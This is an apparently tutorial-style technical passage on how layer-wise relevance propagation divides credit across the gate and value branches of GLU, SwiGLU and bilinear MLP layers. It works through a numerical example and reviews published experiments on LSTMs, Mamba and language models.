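# Relevance propagation through gated transformer layers: GLU, SwiGLU and bilinear MLPs

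## Gated layers and the relevance problem they pose

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as a language model's score for a candidate next word. It works backward from that score, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it, until every input word has a share. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for classifiers whose layers mostly compute weighted sums, which are easy to divide. Most current language models also contain layers that multiply two quantities computed from the same input. A product is much harder to divide, and the rules researchers have proposed for it can differ even on whether an input word counts for or against the output.

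### The gated MLP

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the vector at each position separately. Many papers call the MLP layer a feed-forward network (FFN). In the original transformer, this layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, sets the negative entries of the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

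A gated MLP computes two projections of x instead of one, passes the first through an activation function φ, and multiplies the two together entry by entry:

MLP(x) = W_d (φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

The symbol ⊙ stands for the entrywise product. The projection g = W_g x is the gate branch, and u = W_u x is the value branch, also called the "signal" or "up-projection" in the literature. Each coordinate of the product, h = φ(g)·u, is a hidden unit, and the output projection W_d maps the hidden units back to the width of x.

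Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the layer with a sigmoid as φ and called it the gated linear unit, or GLU. A sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so each gate scales down its value, and they describe the gates as controlling which information passes up the network. They also chose this design to help training, because one term in the derivative of the product multiplies the signal to the value branch only by the gate. No squashing function shrinks that signal further, so deep stacks of these layers keep a usable gradient.

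In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) put the gated layer into a transformer, dropped the bias terms and tried other choices of φ. Because a gated layer has three weight matrices and an ordinary one has two, he cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. Several variants did better than the ordinary layer in his tests, but he offered no explanation for the improvement.

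A layer with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to show how the variants differ. Let x = (1, 2), let the gate weights be (1, 0.5) and the value weights (3, −1), and leave out biases. Then

g = 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2

u = 3·1 − 1·2 = 1

Since u is 1, the hidden unit h is simply φ(2):

| Layer | φ(g) | h in the example |
|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) | 0.881 |
| ReGLU | ReLU, max(0, g) | 2 |
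| GEGLU | GELU, g·Φ(g), with Φ the normal cumulative distribution | 1.954 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU (or Swish), g·σ(g) | 1.762 |
| Bilinear | g, with no activation function | 2 |

The gate's effect on the value depends on φ. A sigmoid gate can only shrink the value. SiLU grows without limit for positive g and dips slightly below zero for negative g (to about −0.28), so a SwiGLU gate can amplify the value or reverse its sign. In a bilinear layer, the two branches are interchangeable, since swapping W_g and W_u leaves the function unchanged. Arguments for favouring one branch over the other usually assume that the gate only shrinks the value, which among these three gates is true only of the sigmoid.

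### Which models use it

SwiGLU is the common choice of gated layer. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) built the attribution method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* around SwiGLU transformers, reasoning that most competitive language models use this architecture. Recent model reports are consistent with this. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open model for consumer hardware, lists 52 SwiGLU layers with 19,968 hidden units each, which makes just over a million gate-times-value products per token. The fully open 7.39-billion-parameter model in *ZGCM-1* (2026) has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each. Alibaba's Qwen3 dense models also use SwiGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a study of how to recover the weights of such layers. The study also tests a Gemma configuration with a GELU gate.

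There are exceptions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has squared ReLU in its expert layers. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model, lists an activation called SiTU-GLU, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a layer in that style:

h = c₄(g)·σ(g)·c₂₅(u), where c_b(x) = b·tanh(x/b)

The function c_b is nearly the identity for small inputs and levels off at ±b. In the example, it changes h only slightly, from 1.762 to 1.627. It matters for attribution, though, because the value branch now also passes through a nonlinear function, unlike in any of the layers in the table.

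### Relevance and conservation

Relevance is the share of a chosen output score that a method assigns to a neuron or an input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, who extended LRP to transformers, start from the assumption that the relevance of a neuron j can be written as a sum of contributions from its inputs i. An input that feeds several neurons then collects its contributions from all of them:

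R_j = Σ_i R_i←j

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Here R_i←j is the amount of relevance that flows from neuron j back to input i. Together, the two equations imply that the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current flowing into a node equals the current flowing out. Conservation puts the relevance scores in the same units as the output score. If the output score is 8 and one word receives 2, that word accounts for a quarter of the score; if another receives −1, it counted against the output. The procedure needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas methods that remove input tokens one at a time need a forward pass for each token.

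Conservation alone does not determine each input's share of the relevance. A rule that gave everything to the first input would conserve relevance without explaining the output. LRP therefore needs a local rule for each kind of operation, and two rules cover most of an ordinary MLP.

For a linear layer, z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i, the standard choice is the epsilon rule. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its weighted contribution:

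R_i = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))) · R_j

In the value branch of the example, x₁ contributes 3 to u and x₂ contributes −2, which sum to 1. One unit of relevance arriving at u therefore becomes 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The share for x₁ is larger than the whole because x₁ raises u by more than its final value, and x₂ lowers it by 2.

The small constant ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, u would be 0.01 and the shares would be 300 and −299. Setting ε = 0.01 reduces the shares to 150 and −149.5, but the stabiliser then absorbs half the relevance. With the actual contributions, the same ε absorbs only about 1%. Arras and colleagues note that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors of an explanation. The calculations on the example layer use ε = 0, since neither g nor u is close to zero.

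Biases absorb relevance too. Arras and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, which keeps its share of the relevance because it has no inputs to pass it to. Achtibat and colleagues count that share as preserved and mention spreading it evenly over the real inputs as an alternative. None of this applies to gated MLPs without biases, such as Shazeer's.

For a function of one variable, a = φ(z), the identity rule sets R_z = R_a. Because z is the only input, it receives all the relevance, whatever the slope of φ at that point. In the SwiGLU example, a relevance of 1.762 at SiLU(g) would pass unchanged to g.

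The identity rule is easiest to defend for functions that output zero at zero input, such as SiLU and GELU. A sigmoid gate already equals 0.5, half its range, when g = 0. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the non-zero output at zero input of softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, behaves like a hidden bias and should absorb relevance. The same reasoning seems to extend to a sigmoid, although they apply the identity rule to every elementwise function with one input and one output.

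### Why a product does not divide

Suppose z = a + b. Setting either term to zero lowers z by the value of that term, whatever the other term is. The two drops add up to z, so the epsilon rule can treat each term as its own contribution to z.

In the bilinear version of the example, h = g·u = 2·1 = 2. Setting either g or u alone to zero lowers h by 2, so the two drops add up to 4, twice the value of h.

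If we build up the product h by raising its factors from zero one at a time, the credit each branch receives depends on the order. Raising u to 1 first leaves h at zero, because g is still zero. Raising g to 2 then increases h to 2, so all the credit appears to belong to the gate branch. In the opposite order, all the credit goes to the value branch.

The sizes of the two factors also do not determine how to divide relevance between them. Multiplying the value weights by ten and dividing the matching column of W_d by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but raises u from 1 to 10. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to the factors' sizes would give the value branch a third of it before the change and five sixths afterwards. The same rescaling works in a SwiGLU layer, because its value branch is also linear.

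Arras and colleagues observe that gated interactions lack the "simple summing structure" of linear mappings. They were writing about the LSTM, an older recurrent network with several gates, but gated transformer layers use the same multiplication.

The difficulty is confined to one multiplication of two numbers per hidden unit. Jantsch and colleagues write the output of a SwiGLU layer as a sum over hidden units, each of which multiplies its own row of output weights (a column of W_d in the notation above). The epsilon rule can divide that sum, giving each hidden unit a relevance R_h. Achtibat and colleagues handle the matrix products inside attention layers in the same way. They treat the summation as already decomposed and look for a rule only for the individual products.

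In the example, every calculation starts from R_h = h, that is, 1.762 for SwiGLU and 2 for the bilinear layer. It is then easy to see how much depends on the split. Let α be the fraction of R_h that goes to the gate branch, and let the identity rule carry it across φ. The contributions to g are 1 from each input, so relevance at g divides evenly, while relevance at u divides into 3 parts and −2 parts. Adding up what each input receives gives

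R₁ = (3 − 2.5α)·R_h

R₂ = (2.5α − 2)·R_h

The two always add up to R_h, so conservation holds for every α. But x₂ counts against the hidden unit when α is below 0.8 and in favour of it when α is above 0.8, and the forward computation does not determine α.

### The choices in order

Applying LRP to a gated MLP first requires choosing α, the share of relevance assigned to the gate. Arras and colleagues set α to zero, a rule they call signal-take-all. The uniform rule of Achtibat and colleagues amounts to an equal split, with α = 0.5. Jantsch and colleagues propagate a target vector instead of relevance scores and give the gate and value paths adjustable weights that add up to one.

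Relevance must next pass through the activation function φ, but only if α is above zero. The identity rule is usually used for this step. Gradient-based methods such as Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, use the slope of φ instead. For SiLU, the two approaches can give quite different results.

Relevance then passes back through the projections W_g and W_u. Both are linear, so the epsilon rule applies to both, and each coordinate of x sums the relevance it receives from the two branches. ε must still be chosen with some care, particularly where contributions cancel, as they partly do in u. A variant called the gamma rule reduces noise in the scores. Achtibat and colleagues use it for the linear layers of vision transformers but keep the epsilon rule for language models, where they saw no noise.

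Last, because every value of α satisfies conservation, the scores need a separate test of faithfulness, meaning how well they predict the output's response to changes in inputs or components. Achtibat and colleagues replace input tokens with a baseline value, in order of relevance, and measure how the model's output changes. If the scores are right, replacing the most relevant tokens first should quickly lower the model's confidence, and replacing the least relevant first should hardly affect it.

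## Giving all relevance to the value branch

The simplest choice is signal-take-all (α = 0), which gives the gate branch no relevance. Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed it for two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017).

Every product in those networks has one factor that is the output of a sigmoid (or, in some GRU products, one minus a sigmoid), so it lies between 0 and 1. The argument in the 2017 paper is that this factor already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much of the other factor to keep. In their 2019 chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues linked the rule to the original purpose of gates, which is to control the flow of information and not to be information themselves.

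The gate still affects the explanation, because its size helps determine how much relevance reaches the product. Halving a sigmoid gate halves h and, other things being equal, halves the relevance that h receives from the layer above. An LSTM also multiplies its stored memory by a "forget gate" at every step. For a slightly simplified LSTM, the chapter shows that the relevance of an input T steps back includes the product of T forget gates as a factor. If each gate equals 0.9, the relevance of an input twenty steps back is scaled down to about 12%, although the forget gates receive no relevance themselves.

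### The gate as a constant

In a gated MLP, signal-take-all amounts to treating the gate as a constant in the backward pass. Once φ(g) is fixed at its value for the current input, the hidden unit is a linear function of x, and the epsilon rule can divide it. In the SwiGLU example φ(g) = 1.762, so

h = 1.762·(3x₁ − x₂) = 5.285x₁ − 1.762x₂

At x = (1, 2), the two terms are 5.28 and −3.52, which add up to h = 1.762. Signal-take-all gives these two terms to the inputs as their relevances.

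This makes the rule easy to implement. A programmer blocks the gradient at the gate, runs ordinary backpropagation and multiplies each input by its gradient. The calculation never divides by u, so it needs no stabiliser. When contributions of 3 and −2.99 nearly cancel, u is 0.01 and h is only 1.762·0.01 = 0.0176. The shares of 300 and −299 therefore become relevances of only 5.28 and −5.27.

The match with gradients is less exact in an LSTM, where the value usually passes through a tanh. The identity rule carries relevance through the tanh unchanged, while backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the tanh's slope.

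### Early alternatives

Other researchers divided products differently at about the same time. Ding and colleagues, working on machine translation, split relevance in proportion to the two factors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used both that rule and an equal split in reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues compared these rules with signal-take-all and added a variant with absolute values. In the table, a = φ(g) is the gate after its activation function.

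| Rule | Gate receives | Value receives | Gate's share in the SwiGLU example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R_h | 0 |
| Proportional | a/(a + u) · R_h | u/(a + u) · R_h | 0.64 |
| Absolute-value | abs(a)/(abs(a) + abs(u)) · R_h | abs(u)/(abs(a) + abs(u)) · R_h | 0.64 |
| Half-splitting | 0.5 · R_h | 0.5 · R_h | 0.5 |

The proportional rule can become unstable when the factors have opposite signs. If u were −1 instead of 1, the gate would receive 2.31 times R_h and the value −1.31 times R_h, and the shares grow without limit as a + u approaches zero. In their sentiment experiments, Arras and colleagues used a stabiliser of 0.001 for the other rules but had to raise it to 0.2 for this one, the smallest setting they tried that kept it stable. Using absolute values keeps the shares bounded, but both rules still depend on the arbitrary scale of the value weights.

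Half-splitting has neither problem, and its justification comes from a different line of reasoning, which the next section takes up.

### The root-point argument

The chapter supports signal-take-all with deep Taylor decomposition. In this method, the relevance of a neuron is treated as a function of the neurons below it and approximated by a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, where the function is zero. Because the zeroth-order term is therefore zero, the first-order terms should account for all the relevance, and each term belongs to one input.

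For an LSTM product, Arras and colleagues model the relevance as the product itself times a constant c:

R(g, u) = σ(g)·tanh(u)·c

They set c so that the model matches the true relevance at the current input. They consider this a reasonable approximation when the rules applied in higher layers, such as the epsilon rule, leave the neuron's activation as a factor of its relevance.

Around a root (g₀, u₀), the expansion is

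R(g, u) ≈ σ′(g₀)·tanh(u₀)·c·(g − g₀) + σ(g₀)·tanh′(u₀)·c·(u − u₀)

The first term is the gate's relevance and the second is the value's. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where tanh(u₀) = 0, that is, at u₀ = 0. The gate's term also has tanh(u₀) as a factor, so it is zero at every root. The root nearest to (g, u) is (g, 0), and expanding there gives σ(g)·u·c for the value's term.

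This differs from the relevance available to distribute, because the model contains tanh(u) rather than u. At u = 2, the first-order term is about twice as large as it should be. Arras and colleagues point out that the mismatch disappears if the value is linear or passes through a ReLU. The original GLU of Dauphin and colleagues has a linear value and a sigmoid gate, so it has no such mismatch. In the GLU version of the running example, the value branch receives all of h = 0.881, and the inputs receive 2.64 and −1.76.

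### Tests on LSTMs

The 2017 paper compared signal-take-all only with squared gradients. Across 2,210 sentences from film reviews, the words with the highest LRP relevance for the class "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while squared gradients ranked "broken-down" and "lackadaisical" near the top. LRP did better than this one gradient method, but the comparison cannot show how much the product rule contributed.

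Arras and colleagues addressed this in a 2019 comparison, starting with an arithmetic task whose correct explanation is known. Each step of a sequence contains one random number, and two of these numbers are marked by being placed in a separate input channel. An LSTM has to add those two, or subtract the second from the first, and ignore the rest. The relevance should therefore be assigned to the two marked positions and increase and decrease with the numbers there. For each task they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and computed relevance on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

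| Rule | Addition: correlation with first and second number | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers (addition, subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 100%, 100% |
| Signal-take-all | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.985, −0.993 | 99.95%, 99.3% |
| Half-splitting | 0.290, 0.515 | 0.077, −0.289 | 54%, 42% |
| Absolute-value | 0.070, 0.124 | 0.012, −0.230 | 18%, 15% |
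| Proportional | 0.008, 0.101 | 0.031, −0.084 | 18%, 15% |

Of the four rules, only signal-take-all passes. Input×Gradient also passes, with correlations of 0.979 and −0.988 on subtraction. Setting each input to zero and recording the change in output works for addition but puts only 25% of the relevance on the right positions for subtraction. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks behave erratically when one of the two numbers is missing because the training data contained no such sequences.

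However, the task suits signal-take-all. According to the chapter, a network with one memory cell has to process the numbers through its value branch to solve these tasks, so the correct explanation assigns relevance to that branch, as signal-take-all does. When Arras and colleagues gave the LSTM more memory cells, the results for signal-take-all got worse. They take this as a sign that the larger networks may also use their gates to store the numbers.

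The sentiment test has no such built-in answer, so Arras and colleagues compared the methods by deleting words. They used a bidirectional LSTM that assigns film reviews to five classes with 46.3% accuracy, and tested it on 1,849 sentences of at least ten words. From the sentences that the network classified correctly, they deleted up to three words, the most relevant first, and measured the fall in accuracy. They scaled the result so that random deletion scores 0 and deleting the words whose individual removal most reduces the probability of the true class scores 100. Signal-take-all scored 97, Input×Gradient 66 and the proportional rule 15. The absolute-value rule and half-splitting scored −1 and −3, no better than random deletion.

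They also started from misclassified sentences and deleted the least relevant words first, which should raise accuracy. In this test, signal-take-all scored 49, Input×Gradient scored 31, and the other three product rules scored at most 11.

This is strong evidence for signal-take-all in standard LSTMs. But standard LSTMs have sigmoid gates, and Arras and colleagues designed the rule for those networks.

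### Features that act only through the gate

A reinforcement-learning experiment in the chapter shows what the rule can miss. An agent moves along a one-dimensional grid that contains a moneybag and some coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end of the episode. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM to predict that reward from the sequence of states and actions, then used LRP to find the steps responsible for it.

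Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The LSTM had learned to store that the agent had the moneybag and to use this to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the moneybag influenced the prediction only through a gate. The proportional rule and half-splitting both detected the moneybag and the moves that led to it, although a little relevance became trapped at the gate's first time step. Half-splitting had been no better than chance on sentiment, so neither it nor signal-take-all was better in every test. Which rule worked better depended on which branch the trained network used to carry the information.

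The same failure occurs in a SwiGLU layer if the value weights in the running example are changed from (3, −1) to (3, 0), so that x₂ enters only through the gate. Then u = 3 and h = 1.762·3 = 5.28. Signal-take-all assigns all of this to x₁ and none to x₂. Yet setting x₂ to zero lowers g from 2 to 1 and h from 5.28 to 2.19, a loss of more than half.

Few features in a real model will be entirely absent from the value branch, so the error is more likely to be a distorted score than a missing one. With the original weights, signal-take-all gives x₂ a relevance of −3.52, which suggests that removing x₂ would raise h by 3.52. The actual rise is only 0.43, because removing x₂ also lowers the gate from 1.762 to 0.731. The score is exact for removing x₂ from the value branch alone, with the gate held at 1.762.

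### Roots of a SwiGLU product

Arras and colleagues did not apply the root-point argument to SiLU gates. The extension that follows is an original derivation and not one of their results. For a SwiGLU hidden unit, the relevance model becomes

R(g, u) = SiLU(g)·u·c

Unlike a sigmoid, SiLU(g) = g·σ(g) is zero at g = 0. The product therefore has roots on two lines, u = 0 and g = 0, and the line on which we expand decides which branch receives the relevance:

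- At a root (g, 0), the gate's term is zero and the value's term is SiLU(g)·u·c. This is the whole relevance, so α = 0.
- At a root (0, u), the value's term is zero because SiLU(0) = 0. The gate's term is 0.5·g·u·c, since the slope of SiLU at zero is 0.5. All the relevance that the expansion distributes goes to the gate, so α = 1.

The expansion at (0, u) is not exact. The true relevance is σ(g)·g·u·c, and at g = 2 the expansion recovers 57% of it. Arras and colleagues accept a similar mismatch for tanh, so this does not seem a good enough reason to rule out the root. The two lines of roots, g = 0 and u = 0, cross at (0, 0), but both first-order terms are zero there, so an expansion at that point distributes no relevance.

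Choosing the nearest root, as the chapter does, no longer favours one branch consistently. In the example, g = 2 and u = 1, so the line u = 0 is closer and the value branch receives all the relevance. Multiplying the value weights by ten and adjusting W_d to match raises u to 10, so the line g = 0 is closer and the gate receives all the relevance instead. If we assign R_h in full, this changes the relevance of the two inputs from 5.28 and −3.52 to 0.88 each.

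We can avoid this dependence on scale by measuring distance in the layer's input x. The point (1, 2) lies 0.32 from the line u = 0 and 1.79 from the line g = 0, and rescaling the value weights does not move either line. But the nearest root still depends on the input. At x = (1, −1.5), g = 0.25 and u = 4.5, and the line g = 0 is much closer. A rule based on the nearest root would therefore assign all the relevance to the value branch for some tokens and all of it to the gate branch for others, with a discontinuity where the two lines are equally close.

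One could always expand at u = 0 and keep signal-take-all, but for SwiGLU this is a choice and no longer follows from the mathematics. The same is true of GEGLU, because GELU is also zero at zero, and of bilinear layers, where even which branch is called the value is arbitrary.

The informal rationale that the gate carries no information of its own is also harder to defend for a SiLU gate, because the gate can amplify the value it multiplies or reverse its sign.

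### Language models with frozen gates

Recent work on language models has nevertheless made much use of constant gates, usually without reference to the LSTM literature. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, blocks the gradient at the whole SiLU gate of each SwiGLU layer and leaves the value path open. He also freezes the attention weights and the scaling factor of each normalisation layer. With no biases in the network, every remaining operation is linear, so the output vector y is a sum of one matrix times each input token's embedding:

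y = Σᵢ Jᵢ·xᵢ

Golden calls the matrices Jᵢ the "detached Jacobian". The forward pass does not change, and the model makes the same predictions as before.

The sum reproduces the output with a relative error of about one part in a million in single precision for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. A revised version of the work, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the gate's response to the input, does not reproduce the output.

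This turns an entire language model into a few matrices for a given prompt, which can be analysed with standard linear algebra and no further training. Golden finds that a few directions dominate each matrix, and that many of them correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading directions in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In a pilot experiment, he used a matrix computed from a phrase about the Golden Gate to steer the model's answers to unrelated prompts towards the bridge. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about ten seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters.

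The low reconstruction error does not show that freezing the gate is the right way to assign credit. It follows from the algebra, and other ways of freezing the same layer reproduce the output equally well. In the running example we could freeze σ(g) = 0.881 and u = 1 and let g vary:

h = 0.881·(x₁ + 0.5x₂)

At x = (1, 2) this linear map also gives exactly 1.762, but it assigns a relevance of 0.88 to each input. The relevance of x₂ is therefore positive here, whereas it was negative under the other map.

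The frozen map also does not describe how the model responds to changes. At x = (1, 2), the true slopes of h are 6.38 for x₁ and −1.22 for x₂, against 5.28 and −1.76 with the gate frozen. Golden states that the matrices hold only at the exact input for which he computed them, so a new prompt requires a new set. The revised paper describes the model as "pointwise" linear for this reason.

Circuit tracing, which maps how a model's components influence one another, uses similar linearisations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its graphs while holding normalisation terms, attention computations and MLP nonlinearities constant. Each edge measures how a change in one MLP's output would reach a later MLP if none of these changed in response.

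*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) freezes only part of the gate. It writes SiLU(g) as g·σ(g) and holds the sigmoid constant, which leaves a linear path through g. It then divides relevance equally between the gate and value branches where they are multiplied, so a feature like the moneybag, which acts only through a gate, can still receive relevance. *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that automatically groups and labels the neurons in a circuit, uses the same tracing method. Arora and colleagues compared their method with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs or activations. They did not test a version with the whole gate frozen, so their results cannot show how much the open path through g contributes.

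## Dividing relevance equally between gate and value

Half-splitting gives half of R_h to the gate branch and half to the value branch, so α = 0.5. The uniform rule of Achtibat and colleagues extends this to a product of N factors, each of which receives 1/N of the relevance.

In the SwiGLU example, each branch receives 0.881 of the 1.762. The gate's half divides evenly between the two inputs, and the value's half divides into 3 parts and −2 parts:

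R₁ = 0.44 + 2.64 = 3.08

R₂ = 0.44 − 1.76 = −1.32

Signal-take-all gave x₁ a relevance of 5.28 and x₂ a relevance of −3.52. Setting x₁ to zero lowers h by 3.22, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 0.43, so half-splitting is closer to the actual effect of removing each input. It also gives some relevance to a feature that acts only through the gate. With value weights of (3, 0), x₂ receives 1.32 of the 5.28 under half-splitting and nothing under signal-take-all.

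One small example is weak support for half-splitting, which did no better than random deletion in LSTM sentiment analysis. The main support comes from two proofs by Achtibat and colleagues and one experiment with a SiLU gate.

### Averaging over the two orders

One of the proofs uses Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount its arrival adds to the payoff, over all possible orders of arrival. Here the players are the factors, the payoff is their product, and a factor counts as zero until it arrives.

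For a hidden unit h = a·u, with a = φ(g), there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to u |
|---|---|---|
| a, then u | 0 | a·u |
| u, then a | a·u | 0 |
| Average | 0.5·a·u | 0.5·a·u |

A product of N factors stays at zero until the last factor is added, so that factor is credited with the product's full value. Each factor comes last in 1/N of the orders, which gives the uniform rule.

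The proof depends on the zero baseline. The product is zero when either factor is missing, so a branch gets no credit when it is added first, however large it is.

### Expanding at the current point

The other proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion. The argument for signal-take-all expanded the product at a root, but Achtibat and colleagues expand at the current values of the factors. They arrange the expansion so that each input appears with its own derivative:

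f(x) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)·xᵢ + b

The bias term b collects whatever the derivative terms leave unexplained. For the product a·u, the derivative with respect to a is u, and the derivative with respect to u is a. Both derivative terms therefore equal a·u, and the bias has to cancel one of them:

a·u = a·u + a·u + b, so b = −a·u

In the SwiGLU example, the two terms are 1.762 each and the bias is −1.762. If the bias kept its share, each branch would receive all of R_h, and twice the correct total would flow backward. Unlike softmax, a product is zero when its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that its decomposition should have no bias. One can drop the bias and rescale the two terms to add up to R_h, or split the bias equally between the terms, which subtracts 0.881 from each. Both methods give each branch half of R_h. A product f of N factors has N equal terms and a bias of −(N − 1)·f,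 and the same steps give each factor 1/N of R_h.

This proof seems weaker than the one from Shapley values. The bias is as large as the function it corrects, so the linear terms are a poor approximation, and the shares are equal because the two terms are identical. The proof also uses "deep Taylor decomposition" more loosely than the term was originally meant. In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues list half-splitting as a rule not derived from such a decomposition. That is consistent with first-order expansions of the SwiGLU product at its roots, which give all the relevance to one branch or the other.

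The zero baseline is less visible in this proof. Each term multiplies a derivative by the factor's full value, which is its distance from zero, so it estimates the loss from setting that factor to zero.

### Baselines other than zero

Achtibat and colleagues prove the rule for a baseline of zero. What follows is an original derivation for other baselines. Suppose that a and u start from a₀ and u₀ instead of zero. The average over the two orders becomes

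Gate: (a − a₀)·(u + u₀)/2

Value: (u − u₀)·(a + a₀)/2

These add up to a·u − a₀·u₀, the difference between the current product and the baseline product. For the bilinear version of the example, where a = g = 2 and u = 1, the shares vary widely:

| Baseline (g₀, u₀) | Gate receives | Value receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
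| (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Setting the gate's baseline to its current value, as in the last row, gives signal-take-all. This rule therefore compares the current state with one in which only the value branch is off, whereas half-splitting uses a state in which both branches are off.

The Taylor argument gives the same shares as the Shapley calculation if we measure each factor from its baseline and divide the bias equally. If we instead drop the bias and rescale the linear terms, the two methods can disagree. For the baseline (1, 0), the linear terms are 1 for the gate and 2 for the value, so rescaling gives the gate a third of the relevance, while the Shapley calculation gives it a quarter.

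The choice between g = 0 and a = 0 as the baseline matters for a sigmoid gate. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at g = 0, so a baseline of g = 0 means a₀ = 0.5. In the GLU version of the example, the gate then receives 22% of the relevance and the value 78%. The gate's share falls to zero as a approaches 0.5 and becomes negative below that. SiLU and GELU are zero at g = 0, so both baselines give a₀ = 0 and the shares stay equal.

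Sigmoid gates also create a numerical problem. In their appendix, Achtibat and colleagues warn that assigning relevance to an input that equals zero makes LRP divide by zero at the next step. Suppose u = 1 and g = 0.01 because contributions of 1 and −0.99 nearly cancel. In a GLU, h is still 0.50, so the gate's half is 0.25, which the epsilon rule splits into about 25.1 and −24.9. In a SwiGLU layer, h is only 0.005, and the same step gives 0.25 and −0.25. Both problems may have contributed to the poor results of half-splitting on LSTMs, although Arras and colleagues did not test this explanation.

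### A test on a SiLU gate

The closest test of half-splitting against a frozen gate comes from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Each Mamba block multiplies the output of a state-space module, which carries a memory along the sequence, by a gate:

y = z_A·z_B, where z_A = SSM(x) and z_B = SiLU(W·x)

The gate z_B has the same form as the gate in a SwiGLU layer. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, start from Input×Gradient and find that relevance doubles at this product. They correct it by rewriting the product as

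y = 0.5·(z_A·z_B) + 0.5·[z_A·z_B]

where backpropagation treats the quantity in square brackets as a constant. The forward value stays the same, and the gradient passing through the product is halved. Freezing one of the factors would also restore conservation, but it would remove one of the two terms in the derivative of the product. They prefer halving because it "better maintains the directionality given by the gradient".

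They test these options by replacing input features with zeros in order of relevance and recording the model's output for its predicted class. The score is the area under the curve when the least relevant features go first, minus the area when the most relevant go first. A higher score is better. The results below are for film reviews (SST-2) and images (ImageNet):

| Treatment of the gate product | SST-2 | ImageNet |
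|---|---|---|
| Half-splitting | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate z_B frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Half-splitting scores 25% higher than the frozen gate on SST-2 and 31% higher on ImageNet. The frozen gate also does worse than no correction, even though it conserves relevance and the uncorrected version does not. On these tasks, losing the path through the gate seems to lower the score more than counting relevance twice does.

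This reverses the LSTM result, and the different gate functions are one plausible reason. But the architectures also differ in other ways. For example, z_A is a recurrent module, whereas the value branch of a gated MLP is a single linear projection. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test freezing z_A, because they expected this to lose information about long-range dependencies.

Their method uses half-splitting only outside the state-space module. Inside the module, input-dependent multipliers control how much memory to keep and how much new input to add. They treat these multipliers as constants, much as signal-take-all treats the gates of an LSTM. When they let ordinary gradients flow through the multipliers instead, the scores fell to 0.577 and 0.144. They report no version with half-splitting inside the module, so the best rule for these multipliers remains open.

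*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) includes the same half rule in a set of LRP rules for transformers and tests the set on models including Qwen2 and Gemma 2, both of which have gated MLPs. It compares the whole set with ordinary gradients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split.

### When the grouping changes the answer

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object that equal division depends on how a network arranges its multiplications. Their example is the product 2·3·4 = 24. Networks usually multiply two quantities at a time, so half-splitting applies twice:

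- If the network computes (2·3)·4, the factor 4 receives 12 and the product 2·3 receives 12, which then divides into 6 and 6. The relevances of 2, 3 and 4 are (6, 6, 12).
- If it computes 2·(3·4), the relevances are (12, 6, 6).

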